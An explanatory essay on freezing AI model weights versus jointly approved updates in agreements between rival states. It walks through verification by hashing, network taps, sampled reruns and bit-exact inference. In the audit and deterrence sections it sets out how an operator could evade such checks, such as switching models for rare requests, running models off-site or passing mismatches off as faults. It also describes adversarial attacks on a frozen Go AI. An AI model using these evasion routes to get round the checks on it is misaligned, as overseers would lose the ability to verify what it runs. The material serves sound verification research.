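# Frozen Weights or Jointly Approved Updates in AI Agreements Between Rivals

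## What would a freeze or an update channel commit rivals to?

Rival states or companies that inspect each other's AI models and then agree to rely on them must decide whether an inspected model may ever change. The *operator* owns and runs a model, and the *verifier* is the rival that checks it. In most agreements one can imagine, each side plays both roles. Under a *freeze*, the operator may keep using the exact version that both sides inspected but may not alter it. Under an *update channel*, the operator may replace that version with a changed one once both sides have reviewed the change. No agreement of either kind is publicly known.

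In a hypothetical case, states A and B dispute a stretch of border where small incidents have twice nearly started a war. Each state puts an AI model in charge of incident response on its own side. The model uses radar, drone footage and patrol reports to classify incidents as they happen, drafts the message to the other capital, and sends patrols orders to hold or pull back. An officer must confirm any use of force. Before the models go into service, each state lets the other's inspectors test its model for several weeks.

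A year later, State B's patrols start flying a new surveillance drone, and State A's model keeps misidentifying it as an armed one. State A wants to update the model with a few thousand labelled recordings of the new drone. State B also wants the false alarms to stop, but it inspected the old model, and an update that teaches the model to tell the two drones apart could also teach it to treat State B's supply convoys as an attack.

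### What changes when a model changes

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the network combines with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. The developers then save the weights to a file called a checkpoint. The *approved checkpoint* is the exact set of saved weights that both parties have inspected and accepted.

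Most of the weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. A layer of the network receives a list of numbers x, multiplies it by its matrix W, and passes the result Wx on to the next step. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data than the original training took. It nudges the numbers in W and leaves a new matrix W′. The difference between the two is the *weight delta*, ΔW:

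W′ = W + ΔW

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67,108,864 numbers, and so does ΔW. Developers often avoid storing that much by using a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small add-on that stores the weight delta as the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

Here B has 8,192 rows and, say, 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. (The matrices have nothing to do with the two states.) Each holds 131,072 numbers, so together they hold 262,144, about 0.4% of the 67.1 million in the full matrix W. The 16 is the adapter's rank, which the developer chooses. At rank 64, the two thin matrices would hold about 1.6% as many numbers as W, and at rank 4,096 they would hold just as many. If a model has 320 matrices the size of W, they hold about 21.5 billion numbers, or 43 gigabytes at two bytes each, while a rank-16 adapter for all of them takes about 168 megabytes.

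The saving makes the update less flexible. With the adapter in place, the layer computes Wx + B(Ax). The matrix A reduces the 8,192 incoming numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 into 8,192 outputs, so everything the update adds at this layer has to pass through those 16 numbers.

An operator can use an adapter in two ways. The first is to add BA to W permanently, which changes nearly every number in the matrix and produces a new checkpoint. The second is to leave W alone and load the adapter beside it whenever the model runs. The approved file then stays unchanged, but the model on the border behaves differently. A freeze that covers only the file would miss this second use, so the rule has to cover the weights that produce the output, including W + BA.

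### How much of an inspection survives a change

State B's inspectors ran simulated incidents and recorded what State A's model did. Each result shows what one set of weights produced from a given input. Once State A changes the weights, the results describe a model that no longer runs on the border. The choice between a freeze and an update channel depends on how far those results still hold for the replacement.

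Rerunning old simulations may not reveal what an adapter update changed. For an input x, the update shifts the layer's output by B(Ax), so it has no effect where Ax is zero. Because A has only 16 rows, Ax is exactly zero for at least 8,176 of the 8,192 independent input directions. An update can therefore drastically change the layer's response to one family of inputs while leaving its response to another untouched. If State B's old simulations all fell in the untouched family, their scores would match perfectly whether or not the update had changed how the model handles convoys.

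A small update file doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, and neither does a small change to each weight. For example, if an output is a weighted sum of 8,192 inputs, each of size 1, moving every weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum increases the output by about 8.2. This is an idealised picture, because real inputs rarely line up so neatly with the weight changes, and a real network stacks many layers with other operations between them.

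Some of the earlier inspection should still carry over to an updated model. State B's inspectors have kept their tests, they know where the original model was weak, and they can run the old and new versions on the same incidents. If State A's update concerns only one drone, most of the earlier findings probably still hold, but it is hard to confirm this without repeating the weeks of inspection. If every update needs a full inspection, an update channel is only a series of freezes, each ending when the next inspected model arrives. It differs from that only if reviewers can examine a change with less work than a full inspection and end up about as confident.

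A freeze avoids that difficulty because the evidence from the inspection still applies to the weights in use. But conditions at the border can still change, and State B's inspectors never tested State A's model on a drone that did not yet exist. Another limit applies to both designs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, point out that a model can verifiably pass a technical test without anyone having shown that the test addresses the worry behind it. A joint inspection establishes what State A's model did in the simulations, but the two states would have to agree beforehand on whether the simulations capture what could start a war.

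### Freezing a model, halting training, listing models

People who talk about "freezing AI" may mean any of three rules. A freeze on an inspected model keeps one set of weights unchanged. A halt on training stops the parties from making new models or further training old ones. A list of permitted models allows the parties to run only the listed models for a given task.

| What State A does | Freeze on the border model | Halt on all training | List of permitted border models |
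|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the inspected model on the border | permits | permits | permits |
| Fine-tunes a copy in a laboratory | permits, unless the rule covers copies | forbids | permits |
| Puts the fine-tuned copy on the border | forbids | forbids the training behind it | forbids until both sides list it |
| Trains a successor from scratch | permits | forbids | permits |
| Swaps in another existing model that nobody inspected | no rule | permits | forbids |

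A freeze on one model need not forbid training a successor. State A can meanwhile build a far stronger model in its own data centres, and the agreement applies only when State A wants to put that model on the border. This makes a freeze much easier for competitors to accept than a halt to training. It also means a freeze does nothing about dangers from training itself or from models used elsewhere.

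As the last row of the table shows, if the agreement only forbids changes to the inspected model's weights, State A can comply by retiring that model and installing another. A freeze meant to support reliance therefore also needs a rule that each side may use only its inspected checkpoint on this border. An update channel is then a procedure for changing which checkpoint each side may use there.

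The rules also differ in what the verifier has to check. For rules on large-scale AI, Baker and colleagues divide the work into checking that *declared* computing was what the operator said it was, and checking that there is no *undeclared* computing, in known data centres or hidden ones. A halt on training requires both checks across a whole country. For the border freeze, State B mainly needs to know which weights are running in one system. That is a smaller task, but inspectors who can verify a halt can't necessarily verify the freeze. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to computing on thousands of AI chips for several months, and fine-tuning on a few thousand drone recordings would need far less. Inspectors equipped to detect large training runs could therefore miss the update even if they monitored every big data centre in State A.

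Under a freeze, each side must live with the known faults of its model and let the other side confirm that nothing has changed. An update channel is more demanding because the operator must disclose something about every proposed change and wait for an answer, and the verifier must keep reviewers available who can answer and have enough authority for their answer to count.

Neither Washington nor Beijing had such a body in mid-2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the most experience testing advanced models but no power over their release, while security agencies with more authority had less specialised skill. China had no evaluator with clear authority. By September the US government was running what the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing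 the Frontier* (2026) describes as a secret, de facto licensing system for US companies' models. That partly fills the gap in authority on the US side, but a secret domestic review would have to change a great deal before a rival could join it.

### Proposals and talks

Existing proposals address different parts of the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted agreements between states. The researcher Cankaya has proposed a verification architecture for checking another party's systems. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

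Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, sets out the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones (the group estimates they could find 98.5%), and move them all into data centres that both sides audit. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at models as capable as the most gifted humans and use those models to work on making stronger ones safe.

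Plan A lets AI development continue because its planners do not expect a halt to last. Alexander mentions New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips could in time produce a dangerous model, and better hardware and algorithms would eventually make such models possible on small, easily hidden computers. These arguments against halting training indefinitely are weaker against freezing one model on one border, where a treaty that lasts ten years may be good enough. Plan A's ceiling limits how capable new models may become, but it does not by itself settle whether a model that a rival already relies on may change while staying under the ceiling.

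Actual diplomacy is much less advanced. According to the Center for American Progress, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank also describes a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that was widely read as a statement of China's conditions for talks. In it, CCTV called for a line between genuine security threats and mere technological competition, and for rules that bind American companies equally. The Chinese side had also raised joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm, the closest either government has come to the inspections in the border case.

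Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. They agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would count as an incident. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would help each side test its own models better without giving it access to the other's.

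The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In the state news agency Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the report does not mention a military pledge. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

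Even a detailed version of that pledge would not settle the border question. State A's officer confirms every use of force, as the pledge would require, but relies on the model's report about the drone overhead, and an update can change that report without removing the officer. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

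## How could one side check that the other's model has not changed?

State B can easily check whether a file of model weights has changed. When its inspectors finish their tests, both states can compute a hash of the approved checkpoint, a short fingerprint that identifies the file without revealing its contents. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so State B can recognise the approved file years later without owning a copy. But State A could keep that file on a disk and run another one, so State B also has to verify that the border system's answers come from the approved weights.

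*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a draft working paper from MIRI, describes a way for hostile states to check that each other's models have not changed. The verifier collects fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves the operator's computers, and the two sides later rerun a random sample of the recorded work. Many of the engineering questions are still open.

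### One request, from radar to verdict

Suppose that at 02:14 State A's model receives radar data and drone footage, and outputs that the drone is unarmed and the patrol should hold. The model's servers are inside a guarded perimeter. Data can enter or leave only through cables fitted with a *network tap*, a device that copies passing traffic. Nobody can reprogram the tap's logic, and it can't distinguish a drone report from a software download. It divides the traffic into groups of packets and computes a hash of each.

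State B's tap sends the hashes over an optical fibre, and a splitter delivers the same hashes to both states. State A recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap isn't sending out secrets. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data, so each state records when the hashes arrive. The hashes act as commitments. State B can't read the footage from them, and State A can't later substitute different footage or a different answer without causing a detectable mismatch. State A keeps the plaintext (the readable traffic) and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which request.

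Weeks later, State B picks some hashes at random, including those for 02:14, and challenges State A to account for them. State A brings the plaintext, the approved weights and a record of how the computation ran into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room holds at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by State A, one by State B and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the plaintext against the hashes and runs the request again. To enforce a freeze, each would also hash the weights and compare the result with the hash from the inspection. The clusters compare verdicts, and only a verdict they agree on leaves the room. If nothing is wrong, the message can be as short as a list of the challenged hashes.

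If State A can't produce plaintext that matches a hash, it fails the audit outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, State A may have used other weights or misdescribed the computation, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with each other, the audit is inconclusive. The last two cases call for an investigation.

A clean audit shows that the approved checkpoint would have given this answer to this input. It doesn't prove that no other model ran, because an altered model that gives the same answer would also pass. That does no harm for that request, but audits of ordinary requests, like State B's old simulations, would miss an alteration that changes answers only on rare inputs, such as a supply convoy at night.

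### Whose chips?

A monitoring chip that both states trusted would make verification simpler, but Cankaya advises against waiting for one. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering the chemistry of the silicon during manufacture, which adds no circuitry and leaves almost no trace visible under an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each state therefore relies on its own chips. Both sides have to trust only passive parts, such as the fibre splitters, which are fused strands of glass. An inspector can check these parts with a microscope.

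Rerunning a large model still takes fast AI chips, which a state may be unable to make or secure by itself. Cankaya proposes withholding the recorded answer from these chips so that a sabotaged one can't fake a match. A small trusted device sends the chips the inputs and compares their result with the recorded answer.

The main alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that shields data in use and can sign a statement of which software and model it has loaded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests checking that the weights in the TEE are the same during evaluation and deployment, which is close to what a freeze needs. A TEE could cover every request instead of a sample, and State A wouldn't have to archive its traffic. But this requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer,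 as the research organisation FAR.AI points out on its page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side would probably have to trust the other's chip industry.

Scher and Thiergart already doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published *TEE.fail*, an attack that gets at protected data through a device on a server's memory connection. AMD confirmed the breach in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fix, because its TEE does not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. State A owns the building and can open every server in it, so State B has to worry about the very attack that the manufacturers exclude. Guards and cameras would help, and Cankaya's design needs them too,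 but in that design one compromised chip in the sealed room can't forge a verdict, because the other clusters have to agree.

### How much can 300 audits rule out?

Rerunning every request would roughly double the computing, so State B takes a sample. Let p be the share of requests that violate the freeze. One random audit comes back clean with probability 1 − p, and n audits all come back clean with probability

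(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a perfect record, State B sets the expression equal to 5%. This gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean audits, State B can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of requests were in violation. If the share had been 1% or more, the chance of at least one failed audit would have been at least 95%.

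The bound barely depends on the total number of requests, so 300 audits give the same bound for a border system with 20,000 requests a day as for a company with billions. The figures below come from Cankaya.

| Random audits, all clean | Violation rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of catching a violation rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | above 0.99% | 25.9% |
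| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | 99.995% |

The rule holds only if State A commits to its records before it knows which ones State B will pick, and if auditing a request always reveals any violation in it.

If State A used a retrained model for every request, many of its answers would probably differ from the approved model's, and the first few dozen audits would expose it. State A would be much harder to catch if it ran the approved model nearly all the time and switched only for chosen requests. If State A handles 20,000 requests a day and State B audits 300 of them, a single switched request has a 1.5% chance of being audited. To have a 95% chance of catching it, State B would have to audit 19,000 requests that day.

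State B can partly make up for this by choosing some of the requests it audits. The commitments stay on file, so after a shooting it can use the manifest to find every request from that hour and challenge them all. That would show whether the approved model was responsible, but only after the event.

The taps also cover only the monitored site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the tapping device in detail but leaves undeclared computers elsewhere out of scope. State A could run an updated model in another building and radio its orders to the patrols. State B receives the diplomatic messages, so it can ask State A to find each one in the committed record. But it doesn't receive the patrol orders, so it would need other evidence of where they came from.

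Scher and Thiergart expected secret data centres to be hard to detect and preferred to track AI chips from the factory onwards. Tracking works best against projects that need thousands of chips, but the 43 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Even if the two countries found 98.5% of all chips, as the AI Futures Project estimates they could, State A could easily hide one.

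### Why an honest rerun may not match

The check described so far assumes that rerunning an honest request reproduces the original output exactly, but on ordinary AI systems it often doesn't. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits long sums among many units that work in parallel, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and the *batch size*, the number of requests that the chip processes together.

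The differences are small. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of document-retrieval systems, found that changing the batch size moved 16-bit results by about 0.0001, while repeated runs under the same conditions were identical. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a large model that always picked the most likely token was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers.

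Their own method tolerates the noise. The operator and the verifier share the random numbers that the model uses to choose among likely tokens, and the verifier measures how far each recorded token is from the one its own rerun would have chosen. On honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. With no more than 300 tokens, the method detected a model compressed to four bits per weight with almost perfect accuracy. When the researchers pooled honest results from different chips and setups, however, the range of normal variation widened, and for one model the smallest deviations could not be told apart from it. They tested compression, altered sampling settings and simulated bugs, but a light fine-tune that changes a few answers about drones could be harder to spot.

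Another approach is to fix the order of the additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this and produces bit-for-bit identical results on different NVIDIA chips. The software slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30% and inference with a Llama model of about a billion weights by around 60%. If two computers still get different results, the paper's protocol finds the first operation where they differ, and a referee with modest hardware can recompute it.

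Other developers make results independent of the batch size, which is enough for reproducible output when the chip and software stay the same. Early versions of this *batch-invariant* inference reduced throughput by about 20%, and *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop for a whole batch when only one of its requests needed reproducible output. Newer methods have less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work into repeatable shapes so that most of the faster routines remain usable, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant software behind its V4 models. A border system that handles 20,000 requests a day could probably tolerate the slowdown from even the older methods.

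*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) has the most useful result for a freeze. It found that most of the apparent randomness in running a model is repeatable. If the operator records the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, the batch size and how it split the model among chips, a rerun can match every bit, with no need to slow the original system. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and operators can avoid those. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chip types on ordinary processors, so the verifier doesn't need the same hardware. In one test on part of a small model, the program reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly.

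Cankaya estimates that imitating the chips for about 3,200 audits a day of a large model would take at least 30 server processors. So far the work covers only NVIDIA hardware, so if State A used Chinese-made chips, someone would first have to work out how those chips round numbers. The work also covers only running a model, and rerunning a training run raises further problems.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. Such a proof shows, without revealing the weights, that a committed model gives a given output. In his overview of the full system, Cankaya cites a method that takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, three chips could prove about 320 requests a day, enough for State B's 300 audits. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not yet reproduce the rounding of the original chips,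 so a proved answer may differ slightly from the recorded one.

### How clear is the line?

The main argument for a freeze is that any different checkpoint is a violation, so nobody has to judge what a change does. The clusters in the sealed room only need to check that the weights have the approved hash and reproduce the recorded answer. State B doesn't need experts to predict the effect of new training data, and State A can't excuse a change by claiming that it was too small to matter or made the model safer. Cankaya describes checking a model against an approved list as unambiguous, whereas deciding whether a new model belongs on the list takes judgement.

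Comparing hashes is simple, but it also rules out harmless changes. Suppose State A wants to compress its model from 16 bits per weight to four, shrinking the file from 43 gigabytes to about 11 so that it runs on cheaper machines. The compressed model may behave almost identically, but its hash is different. The states could avoid some of these cases by inspecting the model in the exact format State A plans to use. They could also agree on a conversion program in advance, run it on the approved file in the sealed room and compare hashes. This would prove where the compressed file came from, but someone would still have to judge beforehand whether the conversion was acceptable.

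It is less clear whether new chips or software count as a change to the model, because they can alter its results without altering its weights. Cankaya found that a major update of NVIDIA's mathematical software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%. Karvonen and colleagues ran one model's unchanged weights on two common software packages and found differences about as large as those from compressing part of the model's working memory. They let the user decide whether such a difference is acceptable noise. A freeze therefore needs a list of permitted chips and software as well as a hash, and the two states must update the list as old hardware goes out of production. Even then, prompts and stored memory can change what a model does without changing its weights.

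Audits of border requests also reveal nothing about a successor that State A is training in a laboratory until State A deploys it.

### False alarms and deterrence

A strict rule also makes false alarms more dangerous. Karvonen and colleagues tuned their detectors to flag 1% of honest samples. If State B applied a test with that error rate to each of 300 requests a day, an honest State A would set off an average of three alarms a day and would have none on only about one day in 20. The 3/n rule applies only when there are no failures, so State B could hardly ever use it. Bit-exact reruns would remove most of these alarms but not those caused by hardware faults and software bugs.

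A failed match doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the audit software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. State A has less reason to fear getting caught if it can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if State B treats every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The states would also need a limit on faults, because State B could rig its equipment to fail, and each deliberate failure can leak one bit of secret information.

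Some causes of a mismatch should be easy to tell apart. If a single flipped bit is to blame, correcting that value should make the rest of the computation match. Different weights would produce mismatches at many points, and probably in neighbouring requests too. If a state switched models for only one request, the neighbouring requests would still match, which is another reason to record the internal steps of sensitive decisions.

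An audit can deter State A without catching every violation. Cankaya takes the condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × penalty > gain

If State A replaced the model permanently, the chance of detection would be close to 100%, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain would deter it. If State A switched the model for only one request among 20,000, the chance would be 1.5%, so the penalty would have to be about 67 times the gain. If it tried this on 46 separate days, the chance of at least one detection would reach about 50%. If State A could pass off half of its failed audits as faults, the penalty would have to double, because an excused failure weakens deterrence as much as a missed detection.

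State A acts on its own estimate of that chance, which may be lower than State B's. It could build a copy of the whole system and practise in secret until it found a trick that seemed reliable. The condition also holds only if State A will still care about the penalty when it arrives. Most of the time it probably will, because it wants the agreement to last, but if it decides to start a war, an audit due the following week is unlikely to stop it.

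## What would keeping a model frozen cost?

If the audits work, then three years after the inspection State A's border model still has exactly the weights that State B accepted. By then, better models are on sale for less money. The old model's training data includes nothing from the past three years, the model still has every fault the inspectors missed, and State B has had three years to look for ways to fool it. State A can reduce some of these problems without changing the weights.

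### Falling behind newer models

At the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, t years after a freeze, a new model can match the frozen model's scores at a cost smaller by a factor of

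13ᵗ

The factor is about 3.6 after six months and 169 after two years. If State A pays $1 million a year to run its frozen model, after two years a new model could match its scores for about $6,000 a year.

The cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A state that freezes the newest model available therefore falls behind faster than one that freezes an older model.

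Other methods give much lower figures. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of a given quality roughly halved each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall at five- to tenfold. Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu followed prices across the whole market, which may explain much of the difference.

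| Estimate | Fall in one year | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 4.3-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 2.2- to 3.2-fold | 25- to 100-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 3.6-fold | 169-fold |

All three overstate what State A could recover by updating its model, because most of the gain comes from new models. Zhu found that the price of a given model fell by only about 10% a year. An update channel that allows only fine-tuning would leave State A with nearly the same model at a similar price. To get the rest, State A would have to bring in a new model, which State B would have to inspect from the beginning. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write out more reasoning before they answer.

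With only 20,000 requests a day, State A may care more about quality than price. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Between then and June 2026, a new model set the record 12 times, or about once every eight weeks. State B's inspection takes several weeks, so if State A submits the best model in the world, a better one may be out by the time the inspectors finish.

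The frozen model still does its job as well as before. State A gives up little by keeping a model that already classifies almost every incident correctly. It gives up much more if the model raises a false alarm every week, because a better one could prevent a war.

### Getting more from the same weights

State A can also improve the *scaffold*, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control software around the model. The board game Go provides the clearest example of how much this can achieve. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A separate search procedure uses the network to examine possible continuations, and users can set how many positions it examines before each move.

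Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that one KataGo network was about as strong as a top-100 European player when it used no search. With the same weights and a search of 4,096 positions per move, it was much stronger than any human.

On the border, State A could have its model check each verdict several times, or add a program that compares radar tracks with published flight plans. The gains would probably be smaller than in Go, because a program can simulate every Go move exactly and nobody has such a simulator for a border crisis. Still, State A would lose less from a freeze that covers only the weights than the price trends suggest.

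But the same improvements weaken State B's inspection. A network that plays like a strong amateur and a program that beats every professional can use the same weights, and so have the same hash. If State B tested the border model with one scaffold and State A then installs a much better one, State B faces a system it has never tested. The states could freeze the scaffold too, but then State A would lose this way of keeping up.

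### Outdated knowledge

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training data ends. If State B opens a new crossing or renames a regiment, State A can easily add the news to a database that the model searches. Getting a frozen model to recognize a new surveillance drone is harder, because its ability to tell one blurred silhouette from another depends on its weights.

Suppose the model misclassifies 2% of the drones it saw in training and 60% of the new type. If the new type makes up a share s of all drones, the overall error rate is

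(1 − s) × 2% + s × 60%

When one drone in ten is new, the error rate is 7.8%. When half are new, it is 31%, more than 15 times the rate that State B's inspectors measured. The rate rises only because State B has bought new drones. State A's model would pass every audit during this time, since its weights haven't changed.

State A could keep a file of corrected mistakes and show the model the relevant ones with each request. But even with good notes, a frozen model may keep making a mistake that training on a few thousand labelled recordings would have corrected. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with repeated attempts, and the results suggested that they struggle to learn from experience.

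The two states could also change conditions at the border to suit the frozen model. For example, State B could fit its surveillance drones with radio beacons so that State A's software can filter them out before their data reaches the model. This would not help with a third country's drones or with anything State B wants to hide.

### Faults that nobody may repair

American voting machines are an example of people relying on an approved version for years. The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems federally, and some states add their own rules. In Iowa, for example, the vendor must report any change to a certified system's counting software, firmware or hardware and supply the test results, according to the Iowa Legislature's *Changes to certified voting systems* (2025).

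A certified voting machine can become less secure without changing. Some run on commercial software, and the maker usually stops issuing security fixes once it declares that software "end-of-life", while attackers keep finding new flaws. The machine's owners can then keep using it unpatched, update it and have it tested again, or retire it.

Retiring outdated equipment can also cause a dispute. In 2025 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission began reviewing voting equipment with end-of-life software for possible decommissioning. Free Speech For People's *Is a Key Federal Elections Panel Doing Trump's Bidding on Voting Machines?* (2025) warned that this could threaten the midterm elections and suggested that the Commission was taking orders from the president. The Commission's *End-of-Life Certification Review and Recission Policy* (2026) came out in January, about nine months before those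 elections.

Rival states would have even more reason to be suspicious. If State A announced that its model had become too unreliable to keep, State B might suspect that this was an excuse to install a model State B hadn't inspected. The two would do better to agree at the start on when the freeze expires, what entitles either side to withdraw a model early, and how officers will run the border without the model.

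The US rules also have an exception for trivial changes. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Software De Minimis Changes* (2019) covers changes that "will not materially alter the system's reliability, functionality, capability, or operation". A change doesn't qualify if it has a reasonable and identifiable chance of affecting the system's performance.

Small changes can be approved quickly. In August 2026 the manufacturer Clear Ballot asked to switch on a sensor already inside its certified machines so that election officials could use it in November. The Commission approved the request the next day, according to its record as copied in API Evangelist's *CBG-CV25-9* (2026). Any testing before the application would have taken extra time.

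A similar exception would help State A with the ordinary software around its model, such as a bug in the program that formats radar data, but it would rarely help with the weights. The drone update is meant to change the model's performance, so it doesn't meet the definition. Even with a more modest fine-tune, State A would struggle to show that nothing else had changed. An engineer can read ten altered lines of code and work out which functions they affect, but nobody can do this with millions of slightly altered weights.

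### A target that stands still

Freezing a model also gives a rival time to practise against it. Wang and colleagues trained a second Go program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy and learned only from its own moves. It could give KataGo's network any position and see the response, but it couldn't read the weights.

The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the attack by adding a simple rule outside the network that stopped KataGo from making harmful passes. KataGo stayed about as strong as before, so developers can sometimes fix a known fault without changing the weights.

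But when they repeated the search against the defended program, they found another weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole ring, apparently without KataGo detecting the threat. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, though training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. Human experts could learn the trick and use it themselves.

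If the ability to retrain had solved the problem, these results would be a strong argument for an update channel. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training. The original attacker then lost every game, but with 8% of the computing used for the defence, the researchers retrained it to win 92%.
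- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. A fresh attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing won 81% of games at a superhuman setting. It won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions, but another attacker still won 42% against far deeper search.
- They built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. A retrained version of the ring attack beat it in 78% of games.

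KataGo's nine rounds of training are the closest parallel to the choice between freezing a model and updating it. After each round, KataGo usually beat the attackers it had already faced, and then the next attacker usually beat KataGo. A frozen model gets no further training, so an attack that beats it can keep working. An updated model can be trained against each attack after someone finds it. For KataGo, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

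How much State A gains from this depends on how fast the two states can approve an update. One attacker in the study was winning most of its games at a superhuman setting after 500 days of computing on a single V100, a chip from 2017. A hundred such chips would do the same computing in five days. If joint review takes three months, State B can have its next attack ready long before State A is allowed to update its model against the last one. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defender that updates while the attacker is still learning. A freeze forbids such updates, and a slow approval process could hardly deliver them in time.

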